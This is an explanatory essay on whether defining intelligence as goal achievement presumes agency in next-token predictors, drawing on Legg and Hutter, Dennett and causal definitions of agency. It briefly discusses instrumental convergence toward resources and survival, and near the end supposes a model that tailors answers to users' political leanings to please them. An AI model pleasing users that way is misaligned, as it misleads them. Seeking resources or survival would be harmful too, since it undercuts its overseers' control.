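# Does defining intelligence as goal achievement wrongly presume agency in predictive models?

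## Next-token predictors and the objection to goal-based definitions

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often use goal-based definitions of intelligence, which define it as the ability to achieve goals. The best-known is from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in 2007 that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

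Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit goal-based definitions of intelligence awkwardly. Developers make them by training a neural network to predict the next piece of a text, which does not seem much like pursuing a goal. Yet these programs answer questions, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Some critics conclude that goal-based definitions presume agency, because they describe every intelligent thing as an agent with aims when at least some intelligent things may have none. The dispute matters because several arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous begin with what an intelligent system would do to reach its goals.

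### How a next-token predictor works

A next-token predictor is a model that takes a text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the task with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". For training, a program cuts the phrase into pairs of a context and the token that actually came next:

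| Context | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| So | long |
| So long | and |
| So long and | thanks |
| So long and thanks | for |
| So long and thanks for | all |

Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies every answer. That is why developers can train on trillions of tokens.

For the last context in the table, the textbook's toy model, which has a vocabulary of four words, gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The score for this output is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The average over a text with T predictions is

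L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

where w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the token that really follows them. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 on "all" costs about 0.82. Had the text gone on with "that", the same output would have cost about 2.53. A probability of 1 on the correct token costs nothing. Over many texts, the lowest average loss goes to a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies: if "all" follows some context 44 times in 100, then 0.44 is the best possible output, and both 0.3 and 0.9 do worse.

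After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the millions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that the average loss falls a little. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Predicting text can require knowledge of its subject. To predict the next token in Jurafsky and Martin's examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", a model needs weights that encode some arithmetic and some literary history.

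A second program generates text by running the predictor in a loop. The program draws a token at random according to the predictor's probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the predictor again. In the textbook's example, the draw after "So long and thanks for" yields "all", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77, and the loop continues until a draw yields the end-of-sequence token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

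During pre-training, the correct token is always added to the context, whatever the model's best guess was. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. A base model's outputs during pre-training therefore never change the text it receives next. In use they do, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

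### Process, network, loop and product

People who argue about whether a language model has goals may use "language model" to mean the training process, the trained network, the loop that generates text, or the product that customers use. A claim about goals can be true of one of these and false of another.

The target of training is low loss, which an algorithm pursues by adjusting the network's weights on the data. Whether the trained network has a target is a separate question, and the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who call an AI "just a next-token predictor" conflate the two. Alexander compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped humans to reproduce, yet a person working on a maths problem is thinking about maths. He also cites research at the AI company Anthropic on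 how its model Claude predicts line breaks, a literal case of next-token prediction. Training rewarded correct predictions without specifying a method, and the researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them.

The trained network is a fixed mathematical function that produces the same scores for the same text every time. Nothing carries over from one run to the next except what the text contains. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the network is a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each possible output based on everything received so far.

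The loop adds a growing text and an element of chance, and people can easily credit the network with something that happened in the loop. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. The loop may have selected 7 only when it sampled that answer, even though the model seems to have picked it at the start and remembered it. If the loop runs at temperature zero, always taking the most probable token, until the final question, and the temperature rises only for the answer, then every run is identical up to that answer. One run can still end in 7 and another in 3, so no run had its own secret number before the answer was sampled.

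AI products contain more than a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One network can also be used in two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. To turn a model into an agent, developers write code that calls it repeatedly, passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser, and adds the results to the context. The safety report calls the tools and this code scaffolding. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code a harness and describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

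Post-training comes between the base model and the product and, unlike a harness, changes the network's weights. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. Instruction tuning keeps the log loss but applies it to a collection of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, people mark the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning or a similar method makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. Models can also be trained on mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several answers to a problem, an automatic checker gives each a reward such as +1 or −1, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward depends on whether the model's own answer succeeded, not on how closely it resembles existing text.

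After all this, the network still outputs a probability for each possible next token, so in form it remains a next-token predictor. But its probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how internet text would continue.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are predictors that have been further trained in this way, and they can carry out long, substantial tasks as agents without close direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the system had trained a scientific model with only high-level human input. That model, it said, outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was a hundred times smaller.

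### The objection

The engineer Eric Drexler puts the complaint about goal-based definitions briefly, in a footnote to the essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026. Defining intelligence solely as goal achievement "seems too narrow", Drexler writes, because producing insightful responses to prompts is surely intelligent behaviour. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. A goal-based definition counts as intelligent only what achieves goals.
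2. Achieving goals requires having them, and having goals is agency.
3. Next-token predictors have no goals.
4. Some next-token predictors are intelligent.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that, under a goal-based definition, no next-token predictor is intelligent. Premise 4 contradicts this. A defender of the definition might deny that language models are intelligent, but to the critic that only shows that the definition is wrong, since it excludes clear cases of intelligence. Or the defender might insist that the definition does cover language models. By premise 2, they must then be agents, so the definition would presume their agency before anyone had examined them.

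Premise 2 is the easiest step to miss, and people sometimes write it into the definition without noticing. Jebari and Lundborg, in an article arguing that the game-playing program AlphaZero cannot become a general agent, quoted Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve "its goals". The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, pointed out that the original wording is "goals", not "its goals". Ngo still agreed that agency and intelligence need to be separated, and expected that this would require moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

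The word "agency" also has more than one sense. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the large language model as "a computational agent" that can converse with people, which seems to require little more than taking part in an exchange. In a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves "general-purpose AI agents" for systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. Premise 2 means something different in each sense.

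Those who hold premise 3 mean it as a claim about the network, usually the base model. It would be an odd claim about products, since developers design AI agents to pursue goals, often ones that a user types in. Those who hold the premise can accept that a prompt may set up a character with an aim and that the text that follows will have the character act on it. Shkolnikov argues that an objective a prompt assigns to a role does not thereby become an objective of the model that generates the role's actions. A similar idea treats the base model as a simulator, which can produce characters with goals while having none itself.

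Premise 4 is supported by performance. Drexler counts difficult reasoning, creative synthesis and problem-solving across domains as intelligence, and people readily call these intelligent in a human or a machine. But much of the most striking performance comes from networks that were trained with reinforcement learning and run inside a harness. If premise 3 is about base models and premise 4 is about these systems, the two premises do not conflict and the objection fails. Both premises have to be about the same systems, and the cleanest version of the objection says that base models are already intelligent and have no goals.

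Critics often add a charge about what the definition does once it is in circulation:

5. Arguments about AI risk move from "more intelligent" to "pursues its own goals more effectively", and only the goal-based definition licenses that step.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a more intelligent system is, by definition, better at achieving goals. The suspected mistake is to read "goals" as "its goals", which turns the system into an agent with its own aims and makes theories about agents apply to it. The main one is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. Drexler does not dispute this claim, but *The Resource Frame* objects that many discussions apply it to any sufficiently intelligent system, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it for systems that actually pursue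 final goals.

The word "only" in charge 5 makes it a strong claim, because other arguments lead to the same step. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that as humans became more intelligent they also became more able to choose their own goals, which makes it natural to imagine that agency always rises with intelligence. Barak proposes a different metaphor for future models. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that the more a system's success depends on making long plans and revising them when obstacles appear, the more consistently it will steer what it deals with into particular states. Soares calls the connection between long-horizon ability and wanting "almost tautological", which sounds like the move charge 5 describes, but "wanting" here means behaving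 as though one wants something, and the argument uses no definition of intelligence. Anyone who presses charge 5 has to show that this reasoning also depends on the definition.

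## Four things meant by agency

Premise 2 of the objection holds that achieving goals requires having them, and that having goals is agency. Whether this is true depends on what "agency" means, and writers on AI use the word in at least four senses:

- Agency as a role: receiving inputs and giving outputs that someone scores. This requires no goal of one's own.
- Agency as interpretation: behaving in such a way that people can predict the system well by supposing that it pursues some goal.
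- Agency as mechanism: selecting outputs because of their represented consequences. Something inside the system stands for what an output would lead to, and this affects which output the system gives.
- Agency as persistent goals: pursuing the same goals across different prompts, situations and stretches of time.

Of the four meanings, the role demands the least of a system. A base model fills it during pre-training, when it takes in text, outputs probabilities and is scored by log loss. A program that forecasts rain fills it as soon as someone compares the forecasts with the weather. Anyone can give a system this role by deciding to score its outputs, and the goal can belong entirely to the scorer. A system can therefore achieve a goal that it does not have, so premise 2 fails unless "having a goal" means something very weak.

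### Agency as interpretation

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes the machine works as built. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player.

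Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He answered the worry that the computer may not really have beliefs and desires by saying that his definition does not require it to. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. In a later essay, *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides, with the view that it is more like having style or talent.

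Timaite and Castelle go further in *Agents without Agency* (2025), arguing that agency is something people attribute to others in particular social settings, not a property of an individual system. They warn that calling AI models agents may shift blame away from the companies that build them. Dennett's ascriptions also depend on an observer, but they can fail regardless of social convention, because someone who misjudges the chess computer's goal will mispredict its moves.

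Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. (Legg is the same Shane Legg who defined intelligence with Hutter.) An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and compares two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a utility function, which assigns a number to each course of events, and supposes that the system picks the best action for it, with some rate of error. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

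P(agent | x, y) = A(y | x) / (A(y | x) + D(y | x))

where A(y | x) is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, give to the outputs, and D(y | x) is the same for the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it, while under the agent hypotheses it was heading for one of the balloons. The numbers below are log losses (negative logarithms of the probability of each observed move) added up over the path, so lower is better.

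| Behaviour | Device cost | Agent cost | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

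The difference of 6.85 in the second row means that those moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses. The third row shows that an agent in this sense can be bad at achieving its goal.

The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The description length, where lower is better, was 64.49 for the device hypotheses, 92.14 for agent hypotheses with a single fixed goal, and 30.30 for agent hypotheses that allowed an occasional change of goal. The observer's computing power matters too. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description can include a program that works out the best actions for any goal. If computing time is not counted, describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description. The distinction between agents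 and devices matters most to observers with limited computing power.

In this sense, premise 2 is close to true by definition. If a system reliably reaches some goal from many starting points, people can usually predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues that goal, but the success of those predictions doesn't show what goes on inside the system.

### Why "it maximises some utility function" is empty

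Interpretation would be worthless if an observer could ascribe any goal whatever. Take a system that always gives the output π(h) after the history h, and define

u(h, y) = 1 if y = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The system scores the maximum at every step. The trick works for a stone, with a function that gives 1 for staying on the path that the stone in fact takes. For a system that acts at random, a constant function will do, since every action is then equally good. So "it maximises some utility function" is true of everything and rules out no behaviour. (The coherence theorems of decision theory, which derive utility functions from conditions on preferences, make a different claim.)

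Ordinary-looking goals can also become empty. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random counts as optimal pursuit of cheese. Under the definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation as an agent, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

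A useful attribution has to be shorter than a list of what the system does. The function u fails this test because writing it down means writing down all of π. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a utility function that takes ℓ bits to describe a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so a function that merely copies a complicated behaviour starts with almost no weight. They contrast this with the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

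The attribution should also predict behaviour in new situations. A u derived from past behaviour alone doesn't cover new cases, and one derived from the complete policy helps only someone who already knows the policy. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and we can predict which way it will go without knowing its training. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. A physiological account would probably not reveal anything that only these behaviours share. Describing the animal as seeking food identifies what they share and makes new predictions possible.

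Even when it is useful to attribute a goal to a system, exactly what the goal is remains open. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one could tell a tennis player who aims to win a match from one who aims to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of fit between a formal model and a system, not an objective quantity. The grid experiments partly support this conclusion, since the observer had to choose the four candidate goals. But once the observer had chosen them, the triangle's moves determined how well each one did, and the differences were large.

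### Agency as mechanism

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in the agents-and-devices comparison. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to compress. Second, the comparison uses only what the system actually does, so it can mistake a lucky fit for agency. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

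*Discovering Agents* defines agents causally, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Suppose the ice then becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the new ice will choose left.

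To test what the mouse wants, the experimenter can make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. It would still adjust to changes in the cheese's location if its choices could affect whether it got any.

A thermostat alone does not meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion for agency. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Applying the criterion to a language model likewise gives different results for its training, its frozen network and the model as it responds to a growing context.

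Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions earned rewards in a different way. Pre-training arguably meets the same criterion, although its outputs affect only the loss. If a developer reversed the scoring so that bad predictions had the lowest loss, gradient descent would produce a very different network.

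A frozen network by itself generally isn't an agent in this sense, because its weights stay the same after training even if the effects of its outputs change. Kenton and colleagues make this point about policies learned by reinforcement learning, and the same reasoning applies to a base model.

A model that adapts within its context is harder to classify. Suppose someone secretly swaps two commands on a coding agent's computer, so that "save" deletes a file and "delete" saves it. The model's weights do not change, but once the context shows that a file is missing, the model may work out what has happened and switch to the opposite command, much as the mouse adjusted to the ice. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, notes that adaptation can happen at very different speeds, from evolution to a person putting on a coat, and that language models can learn some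 things from the prompt.

Whether the coding agent's policy has changed depends on what "policy" covers. The complete function from text to probabilities is the same as before, but the model's behaviour from this point in the text onwards is different. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision is relative to the variables in the causal model, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a blog post summarising the 2022 paper, a critic asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The researcher then suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do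 not just inherit agency from whatever made them.

The reply about evolution also shows that the causal criterion is wider than agency as mechanism. Natural selection adapts organisms to changed consequences without representing those consequences. Similarly, a base model could continue a story about a programmer whose commands have been swapped by having the programmer switch commands, simply because people in such stories do. The experiment of cutting actions off from their effects could help tell the cases apart. If a model correctly represented that its commands no longer reached the computer, but still changed them whenever the definition of success changed, it could not be changing them because of their effects on the files.

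### Agency as persistent goals

A system can select actions for their consequences and still pursue a different goal each time it runs. MacDermott and colleagues treat the persistence of a goal as coherence, measured by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next. They contrast governments, which can keep an infrastructure project going for decades, with early language agents such as AutoGPT, which soon strayed from their goals. AlphaGo, in their view, is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options. A goal's persistence is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world it concerns.

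A goal persists only if something carries it from one decision to the next. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise goal information. In a coding agent, one such store is the text of the user's instruction, which the harness can include in every call to the model. If someone replaces the instruction, the same network works on a different task. The network can achieve either goal without retaining it between calls, so premise 2 is false if agency means persistent goals.

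### Nine cases

The table applies the four senses to each system in use and leaves out the process that made it. The last column uses "pursuing" a goal in the weak sense of agency as interpretation, because a stronger sense would require repeating every dispute about mechanism there.

| Case | Role | Interpretation | Mechanism | Persistent goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No | No |
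| Thermostat | Yes | Contested | No | Contested |
| Program printing the digits of π | Contested | No | No | No |
| Giant look-up table of chess moves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within chess |
| Chess engine that searches ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within chess |
| Weather model that solves physical equations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Base model | Yes | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Base model playing a character | Yes, if someone scores the text | Yes, for the character | Contested | No |
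| Deployed coding agent | Yes | Yes | Contested | Contested |

Orseau and colleagues remark that someone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give the path directly. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple, so simplicity doesn't favor either description. A thermostat may hold one temperature for years, but it faces only one kind of situation, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is persistence.

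The program that prints the digits of π takes no inputs. It has the role of an agent only if a policy may ignore its inputs or have none, which most formal frameworks allow but ordinary usage does not. Saying that the program wants to print π adds no information beyond the fact that it prints π.

The look-up table is a thought experiment, since no computer could store a good reply to every chess position. If one did, with each reply copied from the engine in the next row, the two would play identical games, and "it wants to win" would predict both equally well. But the engine generates possible moves and compares the positions they lead to, while the table only retrieves an entry. Dennett makes a similar point with three characters, described in Lancaster University's course notes *Instrumentalism 2*. Ruth copies Mary's design, while Sally behaves the same way with a different design. All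 three are the same intentional system, so we cannot infer mechanism from interpretation. The table also shows that premise 2 is false for agency as mechanism, because it achieves the goal of winning without representing the consequences of any move. AlphaGo's policy network falls between the engine and the table. It runs no explicit search, but its weights might still encode something about where moves lead.

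The weather model represents the future in great detail, but it is not an agent in the mechanism sense because it does not select forecasts for their effects. If publishing storm warnings began to prevent storms, the model would keep issuing the same warnings until somebody rebuilt it.

All three contested entries for the base model come from the same difficulty. "It aims to give accurate probabilities" predicts its outputs well, but so does "it gives the frequencies found in text like its training data", which ascribes no goal. Whether the model counts as having a persistent goal depends on which description one prefers, since only the first has it aiming at accuracy whatever the prompt. As for mechanism, the model's outputs in pre-training never changed the text that came next, so training did not directly reward taking their effects into account. The model could still have learned to do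 so, because predicting text written by people with plans may require representing where those plans lead.

When a prompt has a base model write the part of a detective, we can predict the text well by supposing that the detective wants to catch the thief. MacDermott and colleagues list such characters as agents. People dispute whether the network represents the consequences of the detective's actions and selects the actions for those consequences, or continues a familiar kind of story. The goal does not persist, because another prompt can have the same network write the part of the thief.

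People can predict what the coding agent will do after a failed command far better by assuming it is trying to make the tests pass than by examining its weights. The agent can also meet the causal criterion within a task, as in the example of the swapped commands, but this doesn't show whether it chose the new command because of a consequence it represented. Whether its goals persist is contested, because the user's goal ends with the task but post-training may have left the network with other goals that carry over between tasks. As a possible example, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a language model that adapts its answers to each user's political leanings might have the goal of pleasing the user.

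## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Goal-based definitions of intelligence predate today's language models. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave one of the shortest in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. McCarthy also thought that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation deserve to be called intelligent, a problem that defining intelligence by its results avoids.

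Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their AI textbook around a related idea, the rational agent. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that people can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They describe the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the input "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. A rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given its inputs so far and its built-in knowledge.

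The designer usually chooses the performance measure. Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Under a measure that gives a point for each clean square at each moment, the robot is rational. If the measure also subtracts a point for each move, the same robot is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. Nothing inside the robot has changed, so the goal people judge it by need not be anywhere in it.

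### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something there, and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

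The agent has to find out what the goal is. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one, and explaining the goal in words works for people but not for dogs. They therefore used a reward, a number that reaches the agent with each observation and indicates how good its situation is. Animal trainers do much the same with treats. In each cycle the environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent replies with an action a. The result is a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The universal intelligence of an agent is

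Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a policy that gives a probability for each possible action after any history;
- μ is an environment, which gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward after any history;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1;
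- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is a complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that records which actions led to which rewards and usually repeats the best action.

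Averaging over environments also removes the effect of luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" A "yes" wins the note and a "no" loses it. By round 13 the intelligent answer is "yes", even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say "no" and survive. But the environment in which "yes" always wins is simpler than the one with the shooting, so it gets more weight in the average, and the player who learned the pattern scores higher overall.

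### What the measure leaves open

Legg and Hutter place almost no conditions on the agent, π. They say it could be a program that outputs the digits of √e, a function that no computer can calculate, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Their introduction lists chat-bots and prediction algorithms among the systems whose intelligence one would like to measure, so they did not set out to exclude predictors. They also say they do not care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent.

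The program that outputs the digits of √e has no goals of its own, but it still achieves a few goals and scores above zero because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does.

Even an environment that seems to call for foresight may not require it. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide at which a player can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the player slides down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). Over the first two cycles, resting twice yields 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding yields 0 + 1/4 = 16/64. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. But a program that always outputs "climb" also gets the highest possible score at the slide, and it looks ahead no further than the √e program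 does. It lacks generality, because it would fail wherever climbing is useless.

The goal is also outside the agent, because rewards are part of the environment, μ. Legg and Hutter note that a more accurate framework would add a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They keep rewards out of the agent's control because an agent that controlled them could give itself the maximum reward.

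Their prose is less neutral than their formula about whether the goals belong to the agent. Shortly before they state the definition, they write that an intelligent individual chooses actions in a way that leads to "accomplishing their goals". Later they say that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, and that the definition applies to any system that can receive and generate information "with view to achieving goals". Ngo was right that the definition itself has "goals" and not "its goals", but the surrounding prose gives readers some reason to read it as "its goals". The mathematics doesn't depend on that reading, because the formula assumes only that a system's outputs can affect a score and that a higher score is better.

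### The Two Coins Game

Those two assumptions still matter for a predictor, as one of Legg and Hutter's own examples makes clear. In the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Compare three players:

| Player | Chance of guessing 0, 1, 2 | Share of rounds won |
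|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/3 |
| Predicts perfectly and samples its guess from the true odds | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8 |
| Predicts perfectly and names the likeliest result | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |

To fit the game into the formula, let a win in round k earn a reward of 2^(−k), so that no player's total reward can exceed 1. The three values of V are then 1/3, 3/8 and 1/2.

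The second and third players know the same things. If each reported its probabilities, both would have a log loss of about 1.04 per round, the lowest possible. The gap between winning 3/8 and 1/2 of rounds comes entirely from the rule that turns probabilities into a guess. For a language model, that rule is part of the loop that generates text, and changing it leaves the network's weights the same. At a temperature of 1, the loop samples from the model's probabilities and wins 3/8 of rounds. At 0.5, the chances of the three guesses become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and it wins 5/12. At zero, it wins half.

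If the coins are biased, the player has something to learn. When each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the chances of zero, one and two heads are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. A player that kept guessing 1 would win only 18% of rounds. A predictor that had learned the bias from earlier rounds would win about 69% by sampling from these chances and 81% by always guessing the most likely result. Learning the bias raises the score under either rule, but the score still depends on which rule the predictor uses.

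The decision rule also contains the goal. If the game rewarded wrong guesses instead, the best guess under the same probabilities would be 0 or 2, each of which is wrong three times in four. A perfect predictor can serve either goal and has no preference between them.

Critics of goal-based definitions have a good point here. Anyone who thinks intelligence is understanding will say the second and third players are equally intelligent, yet universal intelligence gives one of them a higher value in this environment. A defender can reply that making good use of what one knows is part of intelligence. Either way, the measure combines what a system knows with how that knowledge is turned into action, possibly by a single line of someone else's code.

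Naming the most likely result works in this game because guesses do not affect the coins. Where actions have effects, it is harder to turn a predictor into a good player. One approach is to have the model predict what a successful player would do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes how this can fail through a problem called predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose 100 recorded players chose a left-hand door with a locked safe behind it, and only the 10 who knew the combination won. Another 100 chose the right-hand door, and 50 of them won by luck. Of the 60 winners, 50 went right, so a model that predicts a winner's first move will give "right" a probability of 5/6, even if it has learned the combination from the ten records and could win every time by going left.

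*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes another problem, in which a model mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. In records of expert players, a move is evidence of what the expert knew. A model trained on such records may treat a move it has just drawn at random as the same kind of evidence. The paper proposes treating the model's actions as interventions, so that the model learns only from their effects. The problem arises only if a hidden factor influenced the recorded actions, and the paper notes that it may be minor in many practical domains.

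### Giving a language model a score

V(π, μ) is defined only if π maps histories to actions. A language model maps text to probabilities for tokens, so somebody has to decide how to write the history as text and how to read the output as an action. In the Two Coins Game, the history might be a list of lines such as "Round 1: guessed 1, saw 2 heads, won $0". The loop could then treat the next number the model generates as the guess. It would need rules for handling "one", "probably 1", and a paragraph that contains no guess. It would also need a way to shorten the history once it no longer fits in the model's context.

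These choices can change the score. A base model may continue the list differently if its heading is "Notes of a champion player" than if it is "My worst night in Las Vegas", because people would write different guesses under each. Nothing in pre-training makes "won $1" better than "won $0" for the model, since both are text to predict. The network therefore has no universal intelligence by itself. A score describes the network combined with a text format and a decision rule, so one network can have many scores.

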